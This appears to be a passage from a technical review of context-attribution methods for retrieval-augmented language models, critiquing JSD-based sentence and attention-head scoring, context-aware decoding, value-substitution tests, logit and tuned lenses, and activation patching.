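MIRAGE takes less compute than Li and colleagues suggest. They estimate that it takes slightly more than four times as much as ARC-JSD. According to Qi and colleagues, it needs two forward passes, plus one backward pass for each flagged token. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so with $k$ flagged tokens MIRAGE takes about $2(1+k)/|C|$ times as much compute as ARC-JSD. With four flagged tokens, that is about twice as much on TyDi QA but a ninth as much on MuSiQue. Li and colleagues' estimate would be right for MuSiQue if each answer had nearly 190 flagged tokens, although their adaptation of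 MIRAGE to whole sentences may have needed extra passes. Backward passes also take more memory, which matters for long contexts.

### Using the divergence to steer decoding

A model sometimes keeps to an answer from its weights when a document contradicts it. Context-aware decoding (CAD) counters this by boosting the tokens that the context made more probable. Write $p_C$ for the next-token distribution with the context and $p_0$ for the one without it. CAD draws the next token from

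$$q(y) \propto p_C(y)\left[\frac{p_C(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and a larger $\alpha$ favours the context more strongly. CAD uses one fixed value throughout. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, set it afresh at each token $t$ to the divergence between the two distributions:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{JSD}(p_0, p_C).$$

They measure JSD in bits, so $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1.

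Suppose a document gives a new figure and the model's weights hold an old one. With the context, the new figure has probability 0.45 and the old one has 0.55, so greedy decoding picks the old figure. Without the context, the probabilities are 0.05 for the new figure and 0.95 for the old one. The JSD between these two distributions is 0.17 bits. With $\alpha = 0.17$, the new figure's probability rises to 0.57, and greedy decoding picks it instead. With $\alpha = 1$, it would rise to 0.93.

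A fixed value of 1 can make answers worse, because it also boosts irrelevant tokens that the context made more probable. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, Llama-3-70B wrote 1,776, the number of steps to the main deck. AdaCAD corrected the answer to 2,579, but with CAD the model wrote about a man who had climbed the stairs in under eight minutes.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues tested the idea on two edited versions of a question-answering dataset. In NQ-Swap, the documents contradict the usual answer. In NQ-Synth, they agree with the answer that the model itself gives from memory. The table shows how often Llama-3-70B gave the answer in the document, in percent:

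| Decoding | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (no conflict) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 | 69.9 |
| CAD, $\alpha = 1$ | 79.6 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 | 74.6 |

AdaCAD loses much of CAD's gain when context and memory conflict, but avoids most of CAD's losses elsewhere. Across four models and six datasets, it averaged 2.4 points above greedy decoding and 14.2 above CAD. The second figure overstates AdaCAD's advantage, because CAD's $\alpha$ suited only the conflict data. When Wang, Prasad and colleagues tuned CAD for each dataset on Llama-3-8B, AdaCAD's lead was 3.4 points.

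In a later, less favourable test, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026, *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*) found that AdaCAD scored 2 to 3.5 points below greedy decoding on average for three of four base models. The two papers' set-ups clearly differ, since greedy decoding with Llama-3-8B scores 44.6% on Natural Questions in one and 31.6% in the other.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues also separated the cases by what each model could answer without documents. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, AdaCAD answered correctly in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Greedy decoding did little better, at 1.0% to 5.3%, because the models mostly followed the document even without AdaCAD. AdaCAD can't help in these cases because $\alpha_t$ is never negative, so it can only push the model further towards the document.

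The paper's own method adds a test for direction. It moves towards the context if the model's top token with the context is more probable than its top token without it, and towards memory otherwise. JSD still sets the size of the step. This raised accuracy on the wrong-document cases to between 16% and 33%. On the whole conflict benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B reached 63.3% accuracy with this method, compared with 59.9% for a version with a constant step size and 58.8% for greedy decoding. JSD is therefore useful for setting the size of the step, but a large JSD shows only that the context and the weights disagree, not which of them is right.

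### A second copy in the weights

Contrast and removal both fail to detect the model's reliance on a sentence when the model can produce the fact without the context. For example, if the model copied "Canberra" from sentence 1, deleting that sentence only lowers the name's probability from 0.99 to 0.98, because the model can still recall the name from its weights. The resulting JSD is about 0.001 bits.

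When the context states a fact that the model's weights already store, it is like a context that states the fact twice, except that deleting sentences can't remove the copy in the weights. Shapley values give each of two duplicate sentences some credit because some subsets of the context contain only one of them. This fails here because the weights are present with every subset, so a sentence that repeats what they store adds nothing to any subset.

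Under their "low-evidence" rule, Li and colleagues take scores below 0.02 bits for every sentence to mean that the model answered from memory or that the retrieved passages were irrelevant. They would tell the user that "no evidence passage was used", which they consider safer than naming the least bad sentence. Refusing to force a choice is sensible, but the message goes further than the scores do:

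| Situation | Remove one sentence | Remove the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence supplies a fact the model doesn't know | high | high |
| Two sentences each supply it | low | high |
| A sentence supplies a fact the model also knows | low | low |
| The context is irrelevant and the model answers from memory | low | low |
| The context is irrelevant and the model guesses | low | low |

The rule holds for the last two rows but fails for the second and third. One extra run without context would identify the second row. Neither column distinguishes the third row from the fourth, so a low score can't show whether the model read the fact in the document or recalled it.

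Low scores also have other causes. An answer may draw a little on many sentences without depending much on any of them. The earlier words of the fixed answer may make its decisive word predictable even without the context. And when two words are almost equally likely, removing context can change which one ranks first while producing very little JSD.

The threshold is also hard to justify. If 0.02 bits is the median noise, about half of all noise scores are above it, and probably more in long answers, where noise adds up over the tokens. Contrasts between full context and no context are larger. On NQ-Synth, where the documents repeat the model's own answer, the largest token-level JSD in an answer averaged 0.28 bits, compared with 0.45 on NQ-Swap. Agreement between document and memory therefore doesn't reduce the contrast to zero. Context can change the wording or format of an answer without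 changing its content.

A more accurate message would be that the answer does not measurably depend on any single sentence. This would still warn the user, without ruling out that the model used the document.

### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

The value-substitution test in *Cited but Unused* replaces a fact in the passages with a false value, so that the context and the model's weights support different answers. A claim counts as contextual if the model switches to the false value, and as parametric, or from memory, if it repeats the original one. Abbas and colleagues found that 1.2% to 15.7% of decidable claims came from memory, depending on the model.

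When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. That claim is false but counts as contextual. When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still gave the year as 1977, so that claim counts as parametric, even though the model cited the passages.

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest of these rates, nearly twice that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B and above that of the larger Qwen2.5-14B, so model size was not the only factor. In roughly a fifth of cases, the answer contained both values or neither, and most of these cases remained undecided.

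The rate depends heavily on details of the procedure. An earlier version left the passages' titles unedited, so a model could still read the original date in them. Editing the titles and dropping questions that contained the value cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's cases, the answer included the planted value, the value from memory and an objection that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as contextual. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

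Abbas and colleagues used these labels to check how well methods that need less compute distinguish the two kinds of claim. Their AUROC scores, averaged over six models, include one for token-level JSD. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | What it removes | Where it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | whole context | the disputed value | 0.789 |
| Change in entropy | whole context | the disputed value | 0.788 |
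| Change in likelihood | whole context | the whole claim | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out | one passage at a time | the whole claim | 0.613 |
| Entailment model | nothing | – | 0.514 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is low when the model strongly favours one token. The averages give the smallest model as much weight as the others, although it had only six parametric claims. Without that model, the average for JSD falls to 0.767, slightly below the 0.771 for the change in entropy, and the average for leave-one-out falls to 0.602.

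Abbas and colleagues did not run ARC-JSD, so the top row is not a result for that method. Their JSD removes all the passages and looks at one token. ARC-JSD removes one sentence and adds up the divergence over the whole answer, which makes it closer to the leave-one-out row. The intermediate row suggests that most of the gap comes from moving from the disputed value to the whole claim, which accounts for 0.12. Moving from the whole context to single passages accounts for another 0.06. Reading ARC-JSD's scores at a single token might therefore help more than changing what it deletes, but nobody has tested this.

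The substitution test gives the position of the token to score, but a system checking a new answer would have to score every number in it and pick the most suspicious. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668. Abbas and colleagues measured this drop using the change in entropy rather than JSD, but the two perform almost identically in the table. The answers had 3.8 candidate numbers on average, and the scan ranked the right one first in 51% of answers, compared with 26% expected by chance.

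Even with the position known, the signal is less useful than 0.789 suggests. For Qwen2.5-7B, Abbas and colleagues divided the claims by whether the model could produce the value without any passages:

| | Claims | Parametric | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value | 220 | 13.2% | 0.651 |
| Could not | 205 | 2.9% | 0.812 |

A model is more likely to answer from memory when it knows the value, but 191 of the 220 claims in the first row still followed the edited passages. The signal does much worse within that row, where the answer could come from either memory or context. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

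Another result supports this more directly. In the run without passages, the entropy at the disputed value can reflect how the model used the passages only through the earlier words of the answer. Yet this entropy averages an AUROC of 0.77 on the five larger models, the same as the change in entropy between the two runs, so adding the run with passages gained nothing. Measures taken only from the run with passages were no better than chance on those five models.

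The detector is also too weak to act on. For any model and any number of flags, at most 45% of the claims it flagged were parametric, so a user would see more false alarms than correct flags.

The labels can be wrong because the passage and the weights supported the same answer in the original run but conflict in the test. A model might copy a date from a passage when the date looks right, then reject the same passage when the date looks wrong. The test would label the original claim parametric even though the model had copied it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their measurement is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence than as provenance in the abstract. The rates are most informative when the false date is only a few years off, because the model then needs more than common sense to reject it.

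### Teaching the model the facts first

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues changed what the model knows instead of changing the context, using Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with a context of six segments. Three segments came from a collection of texts that they then used to fine-tune the models, and three came from a collection that they held back. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, which shows that the models learned from it.

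They ran ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM before and after the fine-tuning, and compared each method's two rankings of segments by rank-biased overlap. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and gives the top places the most weight. With the setting they used, half of the score depends on whether the same segment comes first.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
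| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.32 on this measure on average, so some of the rankings after fine-tuning are almost unrelated to those before it. But fine-tuning changes more than the facts a model knows, and Trinh and colleagues report no control, such as a model fine-tuned on unrelated text. Some of the disagreement could also be noise in the ranking of segments that barely affect the answer.

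After fine-tuning, scores fell for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the answer's probability. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, since it compares internal vectors instead. This is the pattern one would expect if the model answers from memory when a segment is removed. ARC-JSD was not among the four methods, but its scores would probably fall too, because it also measures how the output responds to removal.

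Trinh and colleagues call the lower scores unfaithful. But the fine-tuned model needs the segments less, so a contributive score ought to fall.

They also tried to use the scores to tell which segments the model had seen in training. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labeled a segment as new if it received more than an equal share of the total score, and as already known otherwise. For the other two methods, they compared each segment's score with how well the model could answer without context. All four methods were close to the 50% that guessing would give, and the best result was 52%.

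The design of this test makes success unlikely. It includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any context and the original model doesn't. The fine-tuned model therefore needs none of the six segments, familiar or new, so removing any of them should change little. An unfamiliar segment would then get a low score, and the rule would label it as known. The result shows that low removal scores can't identify the source of a fact, but it is weaker evidence of how the methods behave when the model needs the context.

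Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid the ambiguity by making sure that only one source is available. Their procedure, AttriWiki, first tests which facts a model can recall, then builds pairs of examples, one that the model can answer only from the context and one that it can answer only from its weights. The labels don't require planted falsehoods, so they don't depend on how a model handles a conflict. However, the examples leave out the hard case, in which the fact is in both the context and the weights and either could have supplied it. A classifier trained on such pairs would still need to be tested on that case, and neither substitution nor fine-tuning provides a label for what the model did in the original run.

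## Tracing the change to attention heads and MLP layers

If deleting a sentence changes the answer's probabilities, some attention heads and MLP layers must have produced different outputs. To find them, Li and colleagues use the JSD, which they also use to rank sentences. They apply the logit lens to turn the output of every head and MLP layer into a distribution over the vocabulary, in both the full run and the ablated run, and compute the JSD between the two distributions.

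### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. A model makes its prediction by normalising the last vector in the residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens does the same to a vector $x$ from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\sigma(x)\right).$$

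In GPT-2, guesses from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers the guesses were often good, and later layers refined them. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor" and a later one correctly completed it as "autoregressive".

The lens works because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a model can easily keep the same directions for the same words in every layer. But each layer could instead rotate the vector and the last one could undo the rotations, which would leave the predictions unchanged and make the middle layers unreadable with the lens. According to the post, the stream probably also holds information that doesn't show up as a distribution over tokens.

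In one of its examples of copying from context, the phrase "when people say plasma" is followed a few words later by "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the readout only in the very last layers. A copied word can therefore appear in the lens readout quite late, even though it is already in the context.

Researchers also apply the lens to the output of a single head. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, this helped identify "name mover heads", which promote the correct name in a sentence about two people, and "negative name mover heads", which suppress it.

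### Scoring every component

Let $a_j^{\ell,h}$ be what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ writes at the position where the model predicts answer token $r_j$, and let $m_j^{\ell}$ be what the MLP layer writes there. The lens gives each of them a distribution:

$$P_j^{\ell,h} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\sigma(a_j^{\ell,h})\right), \qquad P_j^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\sigma(m_j^{\ell})\right).$$

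Li and colleagues then remove only the top-ranked sentence, $c^*$, and score the same answer again. If $\tilde P$ denotes the distributions in this ablated run, the scores are

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\mathrm{Attn}}^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|}\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_j^{\ell,h}, \tilde P_j^{\ell,h}\big), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}_{\mathrm{MLP}}^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|}\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_j^{\ell}, \tilde P_j^{\ell}\big).$$

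They sort the heads into one list and the MLP layers into another.

Ranking the sentences already required both runs, so the model doesn't have to run again if the software saves the internal outputs. But decoding them takes a lot of computation. Qwen2-1.5B has 28 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, which makes 364 outputs per answer token. Decoding multiplies each one by a matrix with about 233 million entries. For each token, this takes about 55 times as much computation as running the model. It is still practical because answers are short and the context doesn't need decoding.

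The component scores share two weaknesses with the sentence scores. When several sentences contain the same evidence, removing one can change the components too little to rank them. The scores also have no sign, so a head that suppresses the right answer can rank as high as one that promotes it.

### Where the high scores are

In Qwen2-1.5B on TyDi QA, the highest-scoring heads are mostly in the higher layers, and the highest-scoring MLP layers are among the middle and higher ones. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for most of the other models and datasets. The exception is Gemma2-2B, which also has some high-scoring heads in its lower layers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They don't explain the exception. They think the general pattern partly confirms earlier work that found "retrieval heads", which copy relevant text from a long context, in middle and higher layers.

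The paper supports this only with heatmaps of each component's average score over many questions. Without counts or a statistical test, it's hard to say how strong the pattern is. There is also no baseline. Deleting any sentence shifts the text after it and changes what the heads can attend to, so some components may score high whichever sentence is missing. Subtracting the scores computed for a low-ranked sentence would show which components respond specifically to the evidence.

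More seriously, parts of the method favour later layers regardless of where the model uses the context. The example Li and colleagues examine most closely shows why this matters.

### Layers 20 to 27 for "A mosquito has two wings."

For this answer from Qwen2-1.5B, Li and colleagues applied the lens to the residual stream twice in each layer, first after the attention heads wrote to it and then after the MLP layer did. They show the most probable token at each point for layers 20 to 27, the model's last eight.

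Several correct words became much more probable after an MLP layer added its output. This happened to "wings" in layer 23, to "A", "has" and "two" in layer 26, and to "mosquito", "two" and "A" in layer 27. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that higher MLP layers contribute more parametric knowledge.

That conclusion doesn't fit the high divergence at "two" in the removal test, which suggests that the model couldn't reliably recall the number from its weights. More likely, attention heads brought in the information and the MLP layers then strengthened it. The readout can't confirm this, because it covers only the full run.

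The late MLP layers also raised "A" and "has", which the model could easily predict without the document. These layers may just be boosting whichever tokens the residual stream already favours, in which case the increase would not be evidence that they use the context.

In the readout, some words, including "has" and "wings", appear in Chinese before they appear in English. Li and colleagues find this reasonable because Qwen2's training data contain a lot of Chinese. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment of a newer lens, also suggests that Chinese models represent things in a mix of Chinese and English. This mixing can distort the component scores because JSD treats all tokens as equally different. A component whose output decodes to "wings" in one run and to its Chinese equivalent in the other scores as high as if the meaning had changed.

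### The lens discards the size of an output

A component affects the stream according to both the direction and the size of what it writes. The normalisation step keeps only the direction. Qwen2 and Gemma2 use

$$\sigma(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector, $g$ is a learned list of weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying $x$ by any positive number $c$ also multiplies $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ by $c$, so $\sigma(cx) = \sigma(x)$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head that writes almost nothing gets the same distribution as one that writes a thousand times as much in the same direction.

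In the model's real prediction, normalisation happens after all the outputs have been added up. The direct contribution of head output $a$ to the final scores is therefore

$$W_U\left(g \odot \frac{a}{\mathrm{rms}(x^L)}\right),$$

where $x^L$ is the final stream. The lens divides by $\mathrm{rms}(a)$ instead, which magnifies the contribution by $\mathrm{rms}(x^L)/\mathrm{rms}(a)$.

Suppose a head's output is a hundredth of the size of the final stream. The head raises the score of "Tuesday" relative to "Friday" by 0.02 in the full run and lowers it by 0.02 in the ablated run. If these are the only two tokens and they are otherwise tied, the head moves the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.505 to 0.495, a JSD of about 0.00005 nats. The lens multiplies both effects by 100, so the probability seems to fall from 0.88 to 0.12, a JSD of 0.33 nats, which is nearly half the maximum.

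The score can also miss a head that carried the fact. Suppose a head writes "Tuesday" strongly in the full run and only a tenth as strongly, in the same direction, in the ablated run. Its distribution doesn't change, so its score is zero.

JSD's fixed range therefore doesn't make scores from different layers comparable, although Li and colleagues intend it to. Two layers can both score 0.33 nats even if one has a large effect on the answer and the other has almost none.

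This is easy to fix because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the stream is a sum, so one can split the final prediction into contributions from individual components. Dividing every output by the size of the final stream, as the model does, would keep the small outputs small. One could then record how much each component's contribution to the answer token's score changes, which would also restore the sign.

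### Later components inherit earlier changes

Deleting a sentence also changes the outputs of components that only respond to what earlier components retrieved from it. In the library example, an MLP layer that reacts to "Tuesday" after an earlier head has copied it could score high without having helped to retrieve the fact.

This scoring favours later layers. In the first layer, the vectors at the answer's positions represent only the answer's own tokens, which are the same in both runs, so the heads' outputs there can change only if the tokens they attend to have changed or moved. Each later layer also receives the changes from all earlier layers. Scores would therefore tend to rise with depth even if the model retrieved the evidence in early layers and took nothing more from the context afterwards.

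Separating components that bring in the evidence from those that react to it requires changing a component itself and seeing what happens to the answer. Li and colleagues tried masking and weakening the components they had located.

### Early layers are hard to read

The lens assumes that early layers use the same directions for the same words as the final layer does. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this often fails. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured some words over others, and its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia's 160-million and 12-billion-parameter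 models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

They proposed the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction first:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{lens}(A_\ell x + b_\ell).$$

Each layer $\ell$ has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, which are trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters.

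*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The table shows how often each lens's top token was correct, in percent:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 |
| 11 (last) | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The correction triples accuracy in the first layer, but only to 9%. The poor readings in early layers are partly due to the logit lens and partly because the model has not yet formed much of a prediction there.

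*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives another sign that logit lens readings from early layers are unreliable. The top tokens in those readings are mostly not among the thousand or so most frequent tokens. Tens of thousands of tokens are less frequent than those, so random choice would give about the same result.

These tests all examine the residual stream. Li and colleagues apply the lens to the separate outputs of heads and MLP layers, where Zhang and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate. If an output points in a direction that matches no word well, the lens spreads probability thinly over the whole vocabulary. This happens in both runs, so the JSD is close to zero. An early head could therefore carry the decisive fact in a form that later layers translate into words, and still get a low score.

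The tuned lens wouldn't necessarily help. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared it with the logit lens and their own Jacobian lens, mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. One prompt required the model to think of Mars to answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" fairly early and mostly skipped Mars. The logit lens showed both, but only in later layers, after meaningless fragments. The tuned lens skips ahead because it is trained to predict the final output, including whatever the remaining layers will compute.

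They also found that in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which doesn't depend on the input. This advantage doesn't help when comparing two runs, because the same constant goes into both readouts and can't reveal that a sentence is missing.

The Jacobian lens replaces the learned correction with a measured one:

$$\mathrm{lens}_J(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\sigma(J_\ell x)\right).$$

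$J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the stream in layer $\ell$ affects the final stream at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand text samples. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On multi-step questions, removing the directions found with the Jacobian lens changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing those found with the other two lenses.

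*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* did not reproduce the advantage on the much smaller GPT-2, so the advantage may depend on the model. Even the Jacobian lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and all three lenses agreed in the last few layers.

The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which measures the influence of prompt segments layer by layer, got similar results when it switched to the tuned lens as a check. But that check used one random seed and a sample of layers, and it applied the lens to the residual stream rather than to individual components.

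The high scores that Li and colleagues found in the last layers can therefore at least be interpreted. Low scores in early layers are weak evidence that those layers do nothing relevant, because the lens might not detect what they do.

### Semantic gain as a cross-check

Li and colleagues check their ranking with a different measure, which they call semantic gain. It shows how far a layer's attention heads or its MLP layer move the decoded token towards the token in the answer. For each answer token $r_j$, it works as follows:

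1. Run the model with the full context.
2. Apply the logit lens to the stream before layer $\ell$, after its attention heads and after its MLP layer.
3. Take the most probable token each time. Call these $t^{\mathrm{pre}}$, $t^{\mathrm{mid}}$ and $t^{\mathrm{post}}$.
4. Look up each token's vector $u(t)$ in the unembedding matrix and compute its cosine similarity to the vector of the answer token.
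5. Record the change in similarity.

In symbols,

$$\Delta_j^{\ell,\mathrm{Attn}} = \cos\big(u(t^{\mathrm{mid}}), u(r_j)\big) - \cos\big(u(t^{\mathrm{pre}}), u(r_j)\big),$$

$$\Delta_j^{\ell,\mathrm{MLP}} = \cos\big(u(t^{\mathrm{post}}), u(r_j)\big) - \cos\big(u(t^{\mathrm{mid}}), u(r_j)\big).$$

Suppose the top token is "three" before an MLP layer adds its output and "two" afterwards, and the two words have a similarity of 0.6. The MLP layer's gain is then $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Li and colleagues average these gains over the answer and rank the layers. Because semantic gain has no values for single heads, they average the heads' JSD scores within each layer before comparing the two measures.

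The measure considers only the top token. If a layer raises "two" from 1% to 45% but "three" is still ahead at 46%, its gain is zero. The next layer needs to add only two percentage points to get the full 0.4. Adding up the gains makes this clearer. Each layer starts where the previous one stopped, so everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{\ell}\left(\Delta_j^{\ell,\mathrm{Attn}} + \Delta_j^{\ell,\mathrm{MLP}}\right) = 1 - \cos\big(u(t^{\mathrm{start}}), u(r_j)\big).$$

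Here $t^{\mathrm{start}}$ is the top token before the first layer, and the 1 is based on the assumption that the model wrote its most probable token. The total for each answer token is fixed in advance and split among the layers where the top token changes. In Qwen2, some of this total may go to layers that only switch a word from Chinese to English.

Li and colleagues argue that a component that matters for attribution should score high on both JSD, which tests whether it depends on the context, and semantic gain, which tests whether it helps produce the answer. They add that removing the sentence lowers the semantic gain of such layers, but they haven't measured this, because the formula uses only the full run. A layer that supplies grammar or retrieves a fact stored in the weights can have a high semantic gain without using the context.

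The two measures also aren't independent. Both use the logit lens, which works best in later layers, and the top token often doesn't settle until those layers. The measures could agree simply because both are biased towards later layers.

### What the rank correlations show

Li and colleagues measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They report values from 6.65 to 8.06. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, they probably multiplied the values by ten, which would make the real range 0.665 to 0.806.

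These seemingly high numbers don't directly measure agreement between JSD and semantic gain. Li and colleagues average the two rankings into a "consensus", then compare each ranking with it, so each ranking makes up half of the consensus it is compared with.

Let $J$ be a layer's rank by JSD and $G$ its rank by semantic gain, and let $S = \tfrac12(J+G)$. Both rankings use the numbers from 1 to $L$ once each, so they have the same variance, $v$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, then

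$$\mathrm{Cov}(J,S) = \tfrac12 v(1+\rho), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(S) = \tfrac12 v(1+\rho),$$

and so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(J,S) = \frac{\tfrac12 v(1+\rho)}{\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{\tfrac12 v(1+\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Two unrelated rankings have $\rho = 0$, which gives $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. Converting $S$ into ranks, as Spearman's method requires, lowers this only to about 0.70. Over all layers, the printed values would therefore be about what we would expect by chance. Solving for $\rho$ gives direct correlations between −0.12 and 0.30.

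However, the paper restricts the comparison to the top ten layers, which changes the exact figure. The notation leaves open which layers remain. For two unrelated rankings of 28 layers, the expected correlation with the consensus is roughly:

| Layers kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.70 |
| Top ten by consensus | 0.50 |
| Top ten by JSD | 0.34 |
| Only those in both top tens | 0.25 |

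The significance marks suggest that about ten layers remain. Over 28 layers, even 0.665 would have a p-value far below 0.01, but Li and colleagues mark it only as below 0.05. Keeping only the layers in both lists would typically leave six or seven, too few for 0.665 to be significant at 0.05. So 0.34 and 0.50 are the most plausible baselines.

All 48 printed values are above both of these baselines, so there may be some real agreement. But the p-values test whether the correlation differs from zero, which is the wrong comparison. With ten layers, a correlation of 0.75 is only about 1.1 to 1.6 standard errors above what chance would give. The 48 values also come from four models and reuse the same rankings, so they aren't independent.

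The correlation between JSD and semantic gain over all layers would be easier to interpret, and Li and colleagues already have the data to calculate it. They would also need to control for depth, because two measures that both rise towards the last layers will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

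## Testing the located components by intervening on them

A component's output can differ between the full and ablated runs without affecting the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example in which one component writes $x$ to the residual stream and a later one reads it and writes $-x$, so the sum is zero whatever $x$ is. Both outputs may change when a sentence is missing, so both components could rank high even though together they contribute nothing to the prediction.

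Attention weights can mislead in the same way, so researchers can only tell whether a component matters by intervening on it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review a study in which heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important when researchers removed them.

### Zeroing, averaging and patching

Suppose a head writes 6 units in some direction when the document gives the date as Tuesday, and 4 units when it gives Friday. The average of 5 units is common to both cases, so only the difference from it, $+1$ or $-1$, distinguishes the two dates.

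Zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0. This removes both the date and the constant 5, which later layers may depend on. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and can push a model far from its usual internal states. If the answer becomes wrong, the model needed something from the head, but perhaps not the date.

Mean ablation replaces the 6 with the head's average over many prompts, here 5. This removes only what varies across those prompts, so the result depends on which prompts are averaged.

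Patching replaces the head's output with its output from another run. Replacing the 6 with the 4 from the Friday document tests only the date. When the other run uses an unrelated prompt, researchers call this resample ablation. For ARC-JSD, the obvious run to copy from is the ablated one. Both runs share the answer's tokens, so one can patch at those positions.

Patching works in both directions. Putting the ablated run's output into the full run shows whether the answer breaks, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. Putting the full run's output into the ablated run shows whether this component alone can restore the answer. If two heads both carry "Tuesday", the two directions disagree:

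| Patch one head | Either head is enough | It takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated-run output into the full run | answer stays | answer breaks |
| Full-run output into the ablated run | answer returns | answer stays lost |

Redundant components inside the model cause the same problem as repeated sentences in the context. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model with several redundant components, patching in any one of them flips the decision but ablating only one does not.

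### Masking ten heads

In the first of three tests, Li and colleagues masked the ten highest-scoring attention heads and measured the JSD between the model's responses with and without the mask. The JSD averaged 2.23 ± 0.12 across all models and datasets, compared with 1.53 ± 0.76 when they masked ten randomly chosen heads.

The gap is smaller than the spread among the random sets of heads. Li and colleagues don't explain the ± figures, but if 0.76 is the standard deviation across random sets and their scores are roughly normal, about 18% of random sets would score above 2.23. They also don't define masking, which could mean zeroing the heads or something milder.

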